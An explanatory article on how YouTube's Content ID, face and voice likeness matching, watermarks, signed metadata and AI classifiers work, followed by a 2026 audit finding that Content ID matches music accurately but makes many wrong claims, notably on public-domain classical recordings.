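# Automated copyright matching and what it teaches about detecting AI likenesses and AI-generated content

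## How copyright matching, likeness matching and provenance marks work

Automated content matching compares newly uploaded files with files that someone supplied in advance, so a platform can find copies without a person watching every upload. The best-known system is Content ID, which YouTube, Google's video platform, launched in 2007 to find copyrighted music and film. A rights holder supplies a recording, called the reference file, and software searches uploads for it. The rights holder also decides in advance whether matching videos stay up and who gets the advertising money. Platforms now use similar systems for faces and voices to find digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of identifiable people. They also use hidden signals, signed records and statistical models to work out whether AI made a piece of content.

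### Section 512 and the Viacom suit

A website that hosts users' videos can face copyright claims over them. In the United States, section 512 of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, shields the host from money damages if it meets certain conditions. The main condition is following a notice-and-takedown process, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the offending material. The host must remove the material quickly and tell the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the host must restore the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues first. The host also needs a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

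Someone who sends a notice declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but states under penalty of perjury only that they have authority to act for the owner. An uploader who sends a counter-notice, by contrast, states under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The uploader also gives a name, address and telephone number and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.

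On 13 March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube and Google for more than $1 billion, and it eventually identified some 63,000 clips. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes Content ID as YouTube's response to this suit and to similar threats from music labels. The threats probably mattered as much as the suit, because Google had licensed filtering technology for music on YouTube in February, a month before Viacom sued (Dilanchian, *beware of google bearing copyright tips*). The supplier was Audible Magic (TechNewsWorld, *Google Shields Own Backside With Antipiracy Filter*). In October 2007 Google added its own video-matching system, which it said went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities" (quoted in InternetNews, *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?*). The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2007) called the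 launch "a sad development" that could restrict lawful uses.

Google was largely right about its legal responsibilities. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that a host loses section 512's protection if it knows of specific infringing items and leaves them up. A general awareness that users infringe is not enough, and the protection does not depend on monitoring. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether YouTube had known about particular clips. Some of the plaintiffs also complained that YouTube let only chosen partners use its identification tools, but the court held that a host may restrict access to its own search technology without losing protection. Content ID is therefore a private arrangement in addition to section 512, and YouTube decides who may use it, what counts as a claim and how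 an uploader may object.

The legal pressure behind the arrangement has since eased. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that section 512's safe harbours are optional, and that two concurring justices thought internet providers now have little reason to comply with them. A host that sells advertising is in a somewhat different position from an internet provider charging a flat fee, because a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, still applies to defendants who profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. Content ID, which had paid rights holders more than $12 billion by December 2024, now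 also has a commercial reason to exist whatever the courts do.

### One upload, from reference file to claim

Suppose a pop song is playing in the background of a wedding video. Before anyone filmed the video, the record label had given YouTube a reference file of the song, along with its title, the countries where the label owns the rights, and the policy it wants YouTube to apply. YouTube computes a fingerprint from the file, a compact numerical summary that software can search far faster than the recording itself.

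A fingerprint has to identify the song despite the noise of the wedding. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on audio identification, outlines one common workflow. The software first converts the recording into a time-frequency picture, a map of how strong each pitch is at each moment. It keeps only a sparse set of landmarks, such as the loudest peaks, and groups neighbouring landmarks into small patterns. One pattern might be a peak at one pitch followed, a third of a second later, by a peak at a higher one. Chatter and compression destroy some patterns and leave others intact. If enough patterns from the upload appear in the index under the same song, in the same order and spacing, the system reports a match. In 2007, Google engineers published tests of a method similar to Content ID's. Arnórsson and colleagues derive from those tests a detection rate of about 90% for degraded ten-second snippets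 and 99.7% for full tracks, provided that a usable reference file exists.

Content ID first checks an upload for a matching recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so a wedding band's version of a song can match too. It checks for both because copyright law protects the recording and the composition separately, and they often have different owners. One upload can therefore receive several claims, such as one from Sony Music Entertainment for a recording and another from the publisher Warner Chappell for a composition.

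A claim is the assertion of a right over the upload, and in Content ID it follows a match automatically. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the owner's settings then determine whether YouTube blocks the video, monetises it (by running advertisements, with the owner sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader) or only tracks its viewing figures. The settings can vary by country, so the wedding video can earn money for the label in one country and be blocked in another. Rights holders choose to monetise more than 90% of claims. However, YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* states that an active claim blocks any "Short" (a short vertical video) longer than one minute, whatever policy the owner chose. A claim does not normally put the uploader's account at risk, but a removal request under section 512 leads to a "strike" against the channel if YouTube finds the request valid.

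Software makes nearly all the claims. In the second half of 2023, YouTube counted 1,008,498,132 automated claims and 3,723,117 that rights holders made by hand, usually because the use was too brief or too heavily disguised for the software to detect. When a match is uncertain, the system puts the potential claim in a queue for the rights holder to review. Uploaders try to avoid matches by mirroring the picture, putting a frame around it or shifting the pitch of the sound. YouTube could loosen the matching to catch more of these uploads, but it would then also flag more works that are only similar, a trade-off that every method below shares.

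### Who may use which tool

Most copyright owners never use Content ID. YouTube offers three main tools, and the more automatic the tool, the stricter its eligibility requirements. The figures for 2025 come from YouTube's transparency report, as reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Tool | Who may use it | What it does | Users in 2025 |
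|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Any copyright owner | Requests removal of particular videos | 295,531 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, and owners who have made a valid removal request | Lists full or nearly full re-uploads and leaves the next step to the owner | 173,338 |
| Content ID | Owners whom YouTube has approved | Scans every upload and applies the owner's policy automatically | 4,454, out of 7,626 with access |

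Those 4,454 active users accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube that year. To qualify for Content ID, an owner must hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that other people often upload. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* lists material that commonly fails this test, including remixes, video-game footage, recordings of concerts and speeches, and music under a non-exclusive licence. YouTube also offers an enterprise version of the Copyright Match Tool, a tier between the standard tool and Content ID, for owners with a long record of valid requests. Small labels and independent musicians can reach Content ID through a distributor or a rights-management firm, which charges a fee or takes a share of the revenue. The count of 7,626 therefore understates how many people's works are in the system.

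YouTube says it imposes the restriction because a bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a bad notice through the webform affects one or a handful. Its report for late 2022 gives the example of a news channel that supplied, as a reference file, a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then placed claims on other news channels and creators who had used the same footage, and on NASA's own channel.

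### Matching a face or a voice

To match a face, software finds it in a frame of video and scales and rotates it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the picture into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that don't individually correspond to features such as the width of a nose. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until it gives similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system then computes a similarity score between an enrolled person's template *a* and the template *b* from an upload. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows: *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.6, and every score above it counts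 as a match. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would find more copies of the face in bad light or half profile, but it would also match more strangers who look similar. YouTube's likeness detection, which searches uploads for the faces of enrolled people, is a product of this kind.

Voice matching follows much the same steps, with a stretch of speech in place of the picture. An audio fingerprint identifies one recording and should not match a second take by the same singer, whereas a voice template should match the singer in any recording. That includes recordings the singer never made, which is why a template can find a clone. But voices resemble each other to varying degrees, so siblings, impressionists and ordinary soundalikes all get some similarity score, and no threshold classifies every one of them correctly.

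The size of the reference collection also matters, because the system compares each upload with every item in it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that a fingerprint service with millions of items needs a false-match rate of at most one in ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, comparing an upload with a million references produces 0.1 false matches on average, so if the errors were independent, roughly one unrelated upload in ten would match something. In the paper's tests, the best image-copy detector still found 75.5% of altered copies at this rate. The errors were not independent, however, as most of the false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. The same arithmetic applies to face and voice templates, where the false matches come from people who look or sound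 alike.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and AI classifiers

Likeness matching asks who appears in a video. Whether AI made it is a separate matter, and platforms have three ways to find out.

A watermark is a signal that a generator, or a later tool, adds to the pixels or sound too faintly for people to notice. A detector built for that watermark reads the signal as a string of bits. It also gets a string of bits from any unmarked file, so it needs a threshold that makes chance matches rare. Kazempourradi and colleagues require enough bits to match an expected key that an unmarked file would pass less than once in a million tries. For a 100-bit key, at least 74 bits must match. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the mark is present, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the file isn't AI-generated, because the generator may never have added a mark, someone may have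 removed it, or the detector may be built for a different company's watermark.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that states where the file came from, which tools changed it and, if the tool reports this, whether AI was used. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its consumer-facing name is Content Credentials. The software or device that writes the record adds a cryptographic signature and ties the record to the exact bytes of the file, so anyone can check whether either has changed. The signature proves who vouched for the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. Re-encoding, a screenshot or a platform's own upload process strips or invalidates the record. The standard therefore allows a watermark or a fingerprint as a "soft binding", which lets someone whose copy has lost its record look it up.

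An AI classifier can judge a file without a mark or a record. Engineers train a model on examples made by AI and examples made by people, and the model learns statistical differences between them, such as those in the fine texture of an image or the upper frequencies of a song. The model then gives each new file a score, and again someone must choose a threshold. Of the three methods, only this one applies to content whose maker did not cooperate. Its answers are also the hardest to check, because the score depends on resemblance to past examples, and a file that is heavily compressed or comes from a new generator may not resemble any of them.

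### Three different questions

Whether an upload matches a reference, whether AI made it and whether its use is unlawful are separate questions, and their answers can occur in any combination. Genuine footage of a senator giving a speech matches the senator's face, contains no AI and is usually lawful to show. If an actor licenses a clone of her voice for the Spanish dub of her own film, the dub matches her voice and contains AI-made sound, but it wrongs nobody. A pirated film matches its reference file and is unlawful even if no AI was involved. An AI-generated picture of a mountain lake matches no one.

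Software can answer the first question fairly well and the second some of the time. The third is about entitlement, the legal right to control a use or be paid for it, and depends on facts outside the file: who owns the work, whether a licence exists, whether the copyright has expired, and what the uploader is doing with the material. YouTube acknowledges in *Learn about the Copyright Match Tool* that the tool can identify only "who uploaded a video first, not who owns it". Content ID takes ownership from metadata supplied by rights holders, and Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube does not require rights holders to enter a copyright's expiry date. They audited the system and found that the matching was largely accurate but many of the resulting claims were wrong.

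A fingerprint match cannot establish whether a use is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unauthorised uses, such as criticism and news reporting. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A fingerprint can measure the amount, but not the purpose or the market effect, so Content ID would match twenty seconds of a song in the same way in a music critic's review and in a bootleg. For a replica of a person, a match doesn't show whether the person consented, which matters most, or whether viewers will mistake the imitation for the real thing.

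### Counting errors when the target is rare

A detector produces a false positive when it flags material it should not have flagged, and a false negative when it fails to flag material it should have. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is easily confused with the detector's error rate on innocent material, but when the target is rare, most flags can be wrong even if that error rate is low.

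Suppose that users upload 1,000,000 videos, that 100 of them contain an unlawful replica, and that the detector finds 95% of the replicas and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other videos.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100, or 95. The other 5 replicas are false negatives.
- False positives: 0.1% of 999,900, or about 1,000.
- Precision: 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 9%.

So a detector that leaves 99.9% of innocent videos alone is wrong in ten flags out of eleven. Even if it found all 100 replicas, its precision would still be about 9%. Precision would rise to 49% if the detector produced a tenth as many false positives, or if there were ten times as many unlawful replicas and the detector stayed the same. Because precision depends on how common the replicas are, a figure from one setting does not carry over to another. Popular songs turn up in uploads all the time, but unlawful replicas of most enrolled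 people are rare.

Precision also depends on which of the three questions the detector is used to answer. Suppose that 900 of those 1,000 false positives do show the enrolled person, in interviews, news clips and replicas that the person agreed to. As a face matcher, the detector would then be right 995 times out of 1,095, a precision of 91%. An operator could truthfully publish that figure even though nine of every ten removals based on the flags would take down a lawful video.

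## An audit of Content ID: accurate matches, wrong claims

Content ID can identify the wrong work, or it can identify the right one and attach a claim that the claimant has no right to make. Until recently, nobody outside YouTube could say how often either happened. To find out, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded thousands of pieces of music whose legal status they already knew. The software rarely identified the wrong work, but nearly half of the classical uploads that should have received no claim received one.

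Their paper is a preliminary draft dated 7 July 2026, and its figures may change. The programme of SERCI's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026), a meeting of copyright economists, lists its presentation for the same day. *Out of Tune?*, an earlier conference abstract by three of the four authors, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, gives the same rates of 45% for wrongful claims and 45% for missed ones. It probably uses many of the same uploads, so the agreement is not an independent check.

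### Earlier studies of takedowns

Earlier researchers mostly studied removals, because removals leave traces. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) examined takedown notices, most of them automated requests to Google's web search, and found reasons to doubt a substantial minority of them. The same method can't be used on Content ID claims, because they don't involve takedown notices.

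Researchers without access to takedown notices can still track which videos disappear. *This Video is Unavailable* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2018) followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube, starting from data collected in January 2012, and reported that opaque, automated systems made it hard to work out what rights holders were doing. *Playing with machines* (Gray and Suzor, 2020) used machine learning to study enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos. Both studies were about takedowns, but most Content ID claims leave the video up, and outsiders can't tell when its advertising money goes to the wrong party.

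Uploaders do see the claims on their videos, so a few people tested the system by uploading things themselves. In 2018 the music professor Ulrich Kaiser posted a video about one of his projects, with out-of-copyright recordings playing in the background, and received a claim in less than three minutes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* reports that he then opened a second account as a test and soon had claims on copyright-free music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. Berkowitz's *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (2023) set out to measure the false-positive rates of YouTube's and Facebook's systems with Beethoven's music, and studied 29 claims. Tests this small can show that wrong claims happen, but not whether small owners fare worse than large ones or whether claims apply only in the right countries.

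### How the audit worked

The new audit is the same kind of test on a much larger scale. Between October 2023 and April 2025, the team uploaded 15,740 videos, each with a blank picture and a piece of music, using an extended quota from YouTube's programme for researchers. They kept the videos private, but Content ID scans private videos too. The team also captured the data that YouTube sends to an uploader's screen. For each claim, these data list the claimant, the right asserted, the countries affected and the policy. They also show whether YouTube has finished its scan, so the team could distinguish a video that had passed from one still waiting.

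The uploads fell into three sets, each with a different correct answer.

The first set was thirty-second excerpts from 4,000 commercial recordings in copyright. The team sampled them from a pool of 907,473 Spotify tracks covering 6,201 genres, in a way that included both obscure songs and hits. If Content ID covered all recorded music, and every owner wanted it to act on matches, all 4,000 would have received a claim.

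The second set was 790 recordings of classical pieces written between 1521 and 1921. The largest source was the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, which gives away recordings of its chamber concerts. The others were the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka's Bach albums and piano pieces that Bernd Krueger generates with notation software. The compositions are in the public domain. The recordings may still be in copyright, but their makers released them under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them. YouTube doesn't allow material under non-exclusive licences in Content ID, so any claim on this set is wrong by YouTube's own rules.

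The third set tested whether claims were limited to the countries where a work is still in copyright. It contained 630 compositions by 22 composers who died less than seventy years ago, so all their music is still in copyright in the European Union. American law counts the term for older works from publication, so some of these compositions are in the public domain in the United States. Stravinsky, for example, died in 1971. *The Firebird*, published in 1910, is in the public domain there, but his *Ebony Concerto* of 1946 is not. A correct claim on *The Firebird* would apply in Europe but not in the United States.

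In the third test, a claim on the recording could hide whether the composition would have drawn one, because Content ID checks for a matching recording before it compares melodies. The team removed high frequencies, altered the pitch and uploaded the piece again, up to six times, until the recording claim disappeared. The claim remained after every attempt for 29% of the 4,707 recordings treated this way, which is good evidence of how much distortion the fingerprints can survive.

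The audit covered only music and did not test fair use. Its videos were blank, with no review, joke or argument, so it could not measure how often Content ID claims a lawful quotation. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) had warned that automated enforcement may put an undue burden on such uses. The digital-rights group EFF interviewed three long-time video creators about Content ID, including a music reviewer and a video essayist, but the audit's sample included no work like theirs. Including it would probably have produced more wrong claims, of a kind the audit does not count.

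### Right work, wrong answer

Content ID made 2,186 claims on the protected recordings, and 2,141 of them (97.9%) named the right work. The team confirmed 1,989 of these by comparing the title and artist on the claim with those on Spotify. They used a language model with web search to check the other 197 claims, and it accepted 152. They had asked it whether the two entries were the same song, so it could have accepted cover versions. In the worst case, where all 152 were different recordings of the right song, the share of claims naming the right recording would still be 91%.

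The decisions that followed were much less accurate.

| What the team uploaded | Correct outcome | What Content ID did |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 protected recordings | A claim, if the owner wants one | Made no claim on 1,814 (45.4%) |
| 790 classical recordings that nobody may claim | No claim | Claimed 359 (45.4%) |
| Compositions in the US public domain but protected in the EU (641 claim observations) | No claim in the United States | Applied 315 (49.1%) in the United States |

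The two figures of 45.4% are a coincidence, and they have different causes.

Poor detection explains little of the shortfall in correct claims, which covered 2,141 of 4,000 uploads, or 53.5%. Google's 2007 tests found detection rates of 90% and 99.7%. At the 90% rate, correct claims covered 59.5% of the songs that the software could have detected, which leaves about 40% without one. At 99.7%, they covered 53.7%. The actual detection rate was probably closer to 99.7%, because the 90% figure comes from degraded ten-second snippets and the audit used thirty-second excerpts taken straight from Spotify.

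Most of the missed songs, then, either had no usable reference file or belonged to someone who had not asked for claims. The audit counts both cases and can't separate them, because outsiders can't see the reference files or the owner's wishes. The 45.4% therefore doesn't distinguish a gap in the system, such as a label trying and failing to register a song, from a band being happy for fans to use its song.

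The 45.4% for free classical music is more plainly an error rate, because none of those uploads should have been claimed. But it covers only one kind of innocent upload, and Content ID's precision would also depend on how much free classical music people upload compared with everything else. Classical music is an unusually hard case too, because hundreds of performers record the same scores. So it doesn't follow that 45.4% of YouTube's 2.5 billion yearly claims, or more than a billion, are wrong.

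The third row's 641 observations each pair a composition with an entry in YouTube's database that claimed it, and the sample includes only compositions that had drawn at least one claim on the melody. So 49.1% is the share of such claims that wrongly extended to the United States. The share of public-domain uploads that would draw an American claim could be quite a bit lower.

### Large owners and small ones

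The missed recordings mostly belonged to independent labels. At average popularity, Content ID flagged about 90% of recordings from the three major groups (Universal, Sony and Warner) and about 58% of those from independents. These figures come from a regression that also adjusts for the country where the label registered the recording. The unadjusted rates are roughly 90% and 51%, and the second is the source of the "roughly 50 percent" in the draft's abstract.

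In the regression, each extra ten points on Spotify's 0-to-100 popularity score raised an independent recording's chance of a flag by 6.7 percentage points, and a major-label recording's by about 2.5. The gap between them is therefore widest among obscure recordings. It shrinks from 32 percentage points at average popularity to 24 at a score twenty points higher, where the estimates are about 71% for independents and 95% for majors. One would expect this if the majors register their whole catalogues and independents register mainly the songs that might earn something.

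Registration fees give small owners a reason to be selective about which songs they register. Arnórsson and colleagues collected the terms of four distributors that register music for independent artists. DistroKid charges $4.95 for each year a single stays enrolled and keeps 20% of the Content ID revenue, so the song must bring in about $6.19 a year for the artist to break even. TuneCore keeps 20% and CD Baby keeps 30%, and neither charges a separate fee. The distributors take these percentages from what is left after YouTube takes its share.

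Many small artists pay a major label for this service. The majors published about 8% of the recordings in the sample, but their names appeared in 36% of the claims, probably because smaller labels hand their Content ID work to companies that the majors own. Sony owns the distributor The Orchard, and in February 2026 Universal completed its purchase of CD Baby's parent company.

Some of the gap is clearly exclusion, though some owners stay out by choice or have never heard of the system. When the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed section 512 in 2020, one complaint about the eligibility policy was that "the little guy need not apply". The Office reported that over 9,000 rights holders had direct access, more than the 7,626 in 2025, so direct access has not widened since.

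### Where the wrong claims came from

Content ID made 417 claims on the 359 classical videos that should have received none. These claims had several causes, the first of which complicates the favorable results on matching.

The system named the right composition in 386 of the 417 claims (92.6%), but the wrong recording in all 417. It might, for instance, identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a different artist's recording from 2010. Two pianists who play the same score produce the same notes in the same order, often at a similar speed and on a similar instrument, so their fingerprints presumably have far more in common than those of two pop songs. Berkowitz (2022) had described the problem from the performers' side in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, writing that the algorithms are not designed to tell a record label's recording from one that a freelance musician shares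 online.

Whether this counts as accurate matching depends on what the claimant says it owns. Arnórsson and colleagues score a match as correct if it names the right composition. That is a fair test for the 122 claims based on melody, but the other 295 were based on the recording. Nobody owns a Bach suite, so a claimant can own only a particular performance of it. Those 295 matches therefore had to identify the right performance, and none did. However, the auditors saw only the labels on the claims, not the reference files, so someone may have registered one of the free recordings under another performer's name. In that case, the system matched the recording correctly and the label was false.

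Labels were a problem among the melody claims. For each claim on a composition, the rights holder fills in a separate entry for the work's title and writers. The system had found the right piece in 109 of the 122 melody claims, but in 71 of those 109, the entry described a different work, according to a language model that the team used to check them. One entry credited Béla Bartók, who died in 1945, with a piece that Joseph Haydn wrote more than 200 years ago.

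Such entries get in because YouTube does little to check what approved owners, and the firms acting for them, enter into Content ID. Raso, in *Beyond Algorithms*, an article for a rights-management firm, writes that "Anyone can apply ownership to anything (with a few exceptions)." Only approved owners and their firms can use the system, so he overstates the problem when he adds that anyone on the planet could claim the publishing rights in "Hey Jude".

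The claims that crossed the Atlantic have a duller explanation. Rights holders seem to set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue at once. If they kept track of individual pieces, claims on works still in copyright in the United States would cover that country far more often than claims on works in its public domain. The actual figures were 62% and 49%. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between six and nine percentage points. So knowing who wrote a piece says more about whether a claim will reach American viewers than knowing whether American copyright still covers it. (The 38% of claims that left out the United States for works in copyright there are not necessarily errors, as another publisher may own the American rights.)

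YouTube could catch many of these errors even without expiry dates from rights holders. Working out an American copyright term properly can take a specialist lawyer, but the team instead used three cheap methods: the publication year, the notes on a public archive of scores, and a language model with web search, which cost less than 50 cents per composition. The methods disagreed on only 25 of the 626 compositions that at least two of them could classify. They may share some mistakes, since two draw on the same archive, but they would have been good enough to flag *The Firebird* for human review.

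### One claimant in 81 of the 417

LatinAutorPerf appears in 81 of the 417 wrong claims (19.4%), about twice as many as the next claimant, Universal's publishing arm, with 40. Arnórsson and colleagues write that LatinAutorPerf systematically asserts rights in compositions it neither owns nor represents, and they cite complaints about it from creators on Reddit. Its claims in the sample relied on false information about who composed the music, including the claim on the Haydn piece credited to Bartók. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over material that is in the public domain or belongs to someone else.

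The evidence that these claims were wrong is strong, because the music was free for anyone to use, but the evidence about intent is weaker. A company that loads a large, badly kept spreadsheet of composers into YouTube's database would produce much the same pattern as one that lies, and the draft does not include a reply from LatinAutorPerf or YouTube. Intent hardly matters to the person whose video is claimed, but it matters for preventing more wrong claims, since better data checks would stop a careless company but might only slow down a dishonest one.

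The 2025 abstract says that "copyright trolls" drove the wrongful claims, but the 2026 draft puts more of the blame on incomplete and unverified data. Its numbers support the change. Without LatinAutorPerf, there would still have been 336 wrong claims, spread over dozens of claimant names. Universal's record label made 21 of them, Sony's made 6 and Warner's made 2, mostly because the system had mistaken a free performance for one of theirs. Still, LatinAutorPerf had passed whatever vetting YouTube does, which is a reason to doubt that opening Content ID to everyone would be harmless.

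### What a wrong claim costs YouTube

In 402 of the 417 wrong claims, the claimant asked YouTube to run advertisements and pay it the claimant's share, and only 11 claims blocked the video. The draft's appendix has a simple model of why a platform might tolerate this. Suppose a video earns $100 from advertising, and YouTube keeps $45 and pays $55 to either the uploader or the claimant. A wrong claim moves the $55 from the uploader to the claimant and leaves YouTube's $45 unchanged. Checks that prevent the claim would save the uploader $55, but YouTube, which would pay for the checks, would save only *D*, its own cost from wrong claims in disputes, compliance and reputation.

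The model also allows uploaders and claimants to receive different shares of advertising revenue. If *r* is the revenue, *γ* the uploader's share and *α* the claimant's share, then YouTube gains *D* − *r*(*γ* − *α*) from preventing a wrong claim. This equals *D* when the shares are equal and is less than *D* when the uploader's share is larger. Society's gain exceeds YouTube's by the uploader's lost income, *γr*, plus whatever viewers lose when a claimant blocks a video. (This treats the claimant's income as worth nothing to society, which seems right for money that the claimant was not entitled to.) A company that weighs only its own gain will therefore check less than it should.

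The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured *D*, and it may not be small. If wrong claims did YouTube no harm, it would have little reason to restrict access to Content ID so tightly. The model does explain why YouTube checks applicants for access more carefully than the material they later submit. YouTube leaves most of the correcting to uploaders, who disputed 0.51% of claims in 2025.

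## Why few people dispute a Content ID claim

In 2025, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, leaving about 2.49 billion undisputed. According to TorrentFreak, which took the figures from YouTube's transparency report, uploaders won 67.42% of these disputes, or about 8.66 million.

YouTube takes the low dispute rate as a good sign. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), the YouTube blog post that introduced the first transparency report, pointed to "low levels of disputes relative to total claims", particularly for automated tools. In its report for late 2022, YouTube attributed the low dispute rate for automated claims to years of tuning and wrote that uploaders who do object have "real recourse". In a reply to the first report, EFF called it "laughable" to infer from rare disputes that Content ID works. EFF argued that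 uploaders don't dispute claims because the process confuses them and they fear losing their channels.

Many uploaders also don't dispute claims because they don't care. A couple whose wedding video attracts a claim were probably never going to earn anything from it. The claim will usually just add advertisements, and the couple know they used the song. So an uploader may stay silent because the claim is right, because objecting looks risky, or because little is at stake, and the dispute rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

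The dispute rate has hardly changed. Tubefilter's *YouTube Dismissed 60% Of Copyright Claims Disputed* (2021) reports 722,649,569 claims and 3,698,019 disputes for the first half of 2021, also a rate of 0.51%. In September 2022, YouTube cut the time a claimant has to answer an appeal from 30 days to seven. If slow appeals had been the main deterrent, we would expect more disputes since then.

### What 8.66 million reversals can prove

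Claimants gave up, or failed to defend, 8.66 million claims in one year, or 0.35% of the total. Neither this share nor the 67% of disputes that uploaders won is a reliable error rate, because someone who bought a licence or played the music herself is far more likely to dispute a claim than someone who copied a film. If the 67% applied to undisputed claims, about 1.7 billion claims a year would be wrong, which is hard to believe given how many pop songs are on the platform. The 0.35% is the error rate only if every claim was right unless an uploader disputed it and won.

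If we assume for now that every reversed claim was wrong, then *e* × *q* = 0.35%, where *e* is the share of all claims that are wrong and *q* is the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute successfully. YouTube's figures don't determine *e* or *q* separately.

| If uploaders successfully dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| every wrong claim | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
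| one wrong claim in ten | 87 million | 3.5% |
| one wrong claim in a hundred | 866 million | 35% |

YouTube's interpretation requires values close to those in the top row, while EFF's fits the rows below it. To find *e*, someone would have to check a random sample of all claims, disputed or not.

We also can't assume that every reversed claim was wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives one combined percentage for both outcomes. The only available breakdown comes from the 29 claims in *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, the experiment with Beethoven's music, where claimants released 8 and let 21 expire. Those were probably bad claims that nobody wanted to defend. But a small label can also lose a valid claim because the only person who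 handles disputes is away.

Other errors make YouTube's count of successful disputes too low. When a claimant reinstates a claim, YouTube counts the dispute as a failure for the uploader, even though the claimant decided the dispute itself. Uploaders who appealed against such decisions in 2025 won 75% of the time, so many claimants had reinstated claims that they then did not defend. YouTube also misses disputes filed after its count, which it took in April 2024 for claims made in late 2023.

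The audit's 45.4% for free classical music doesn't give *e* either, because Arnórsson and colleagues measured the share of unclaimable uploads that receive a claim, not the share of claims that are wrong, which can be very different.

The share of Content ID claims that are wrong depends on how many music uploads are unclaimable, which nobody outside YouTube knows. In the audit, Content ID claimed 45.4% of the unclaimable uploads and 54.7% of those in copyright. At those rates, if 1,000 of every 100,000 uploads containing music are unclaimable, it makes 454 wrong claims and about 54,100 right ones, so 0.8% of claims are wrong. If 20,000 are unclaimable, it makes 9,080 wrong claims and about 43,700 right ones, so 17% are wrong. Since uploaders successfully dispute 0.35% of all claims, that would mean they successfully dispute about four in ten wrong claims in the first case and about one in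 fifty in the second.

Comparing dispute rates across YouTube's tools doesn't settle why few people dispute claims either. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rights holders made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones. The software could be more accurate than people, but the gap could also arise because many claims made by hand are for brief clips, and uploaders who use a brief clip in a review have one of the better arguments for fair use.

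Uploaders object much more often when their whole video is removed. In 2025, they sent counter-notices against 9.9% of removals made through the public webform, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID, even though a counter-notice requires far more of them. This suggests that people object when enough is at stake. But the webform also attracts more bad requests. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of webform requests in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, so bad requests presumably account for some of the extra objections.

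### From a dispute to a lawsuit

Suppose a pianist posts her own performance of a Bach suite, and a record label claims the video and puts advertisements on it. She could remove the music, which would make the video silent, or do nothing. She could also dispute the claim, but YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* tells her to do so only if she is confident that she has all the necessary rights. The page suggests legal advice if she is unsure and warns of penalties for repeated or malicious abuse of the process. She can't cancel a dispute once she has sent it.

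The label has 30 days to respond to the dispute, and it decides the outcome. YouTube says it leaves the decision to the label because it can't determine who owns a work, who has a licence or whether a use is fair. The label can release the claim, let it expire or reinstate it. It can also send a formal removal request at any point, which could lead to the removal of the uploader's video and a strike against the channel.

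The first risk of disputing a claim is that it draws attention. Software made the claim, so a dispute is probably the first time anyone other than the uploader gets involved, as EFF points out in its 2020 study of Content ID and fair use. One creator in the study received removal requests only after he had challenged Content ID claims.

If the label reinstates the claim, the pianist may be able to appeal, though according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* she may first have to complete a one-time verification. If she appeals, the label can no longer reinstate the claim. It has seven days to release the claim, send a removal request or let the claim expire. If the claim had blocked her video, she could have skipped the dispute and started with the appeal, which would have got her an answer sooner but also put her one step closer to a strike.

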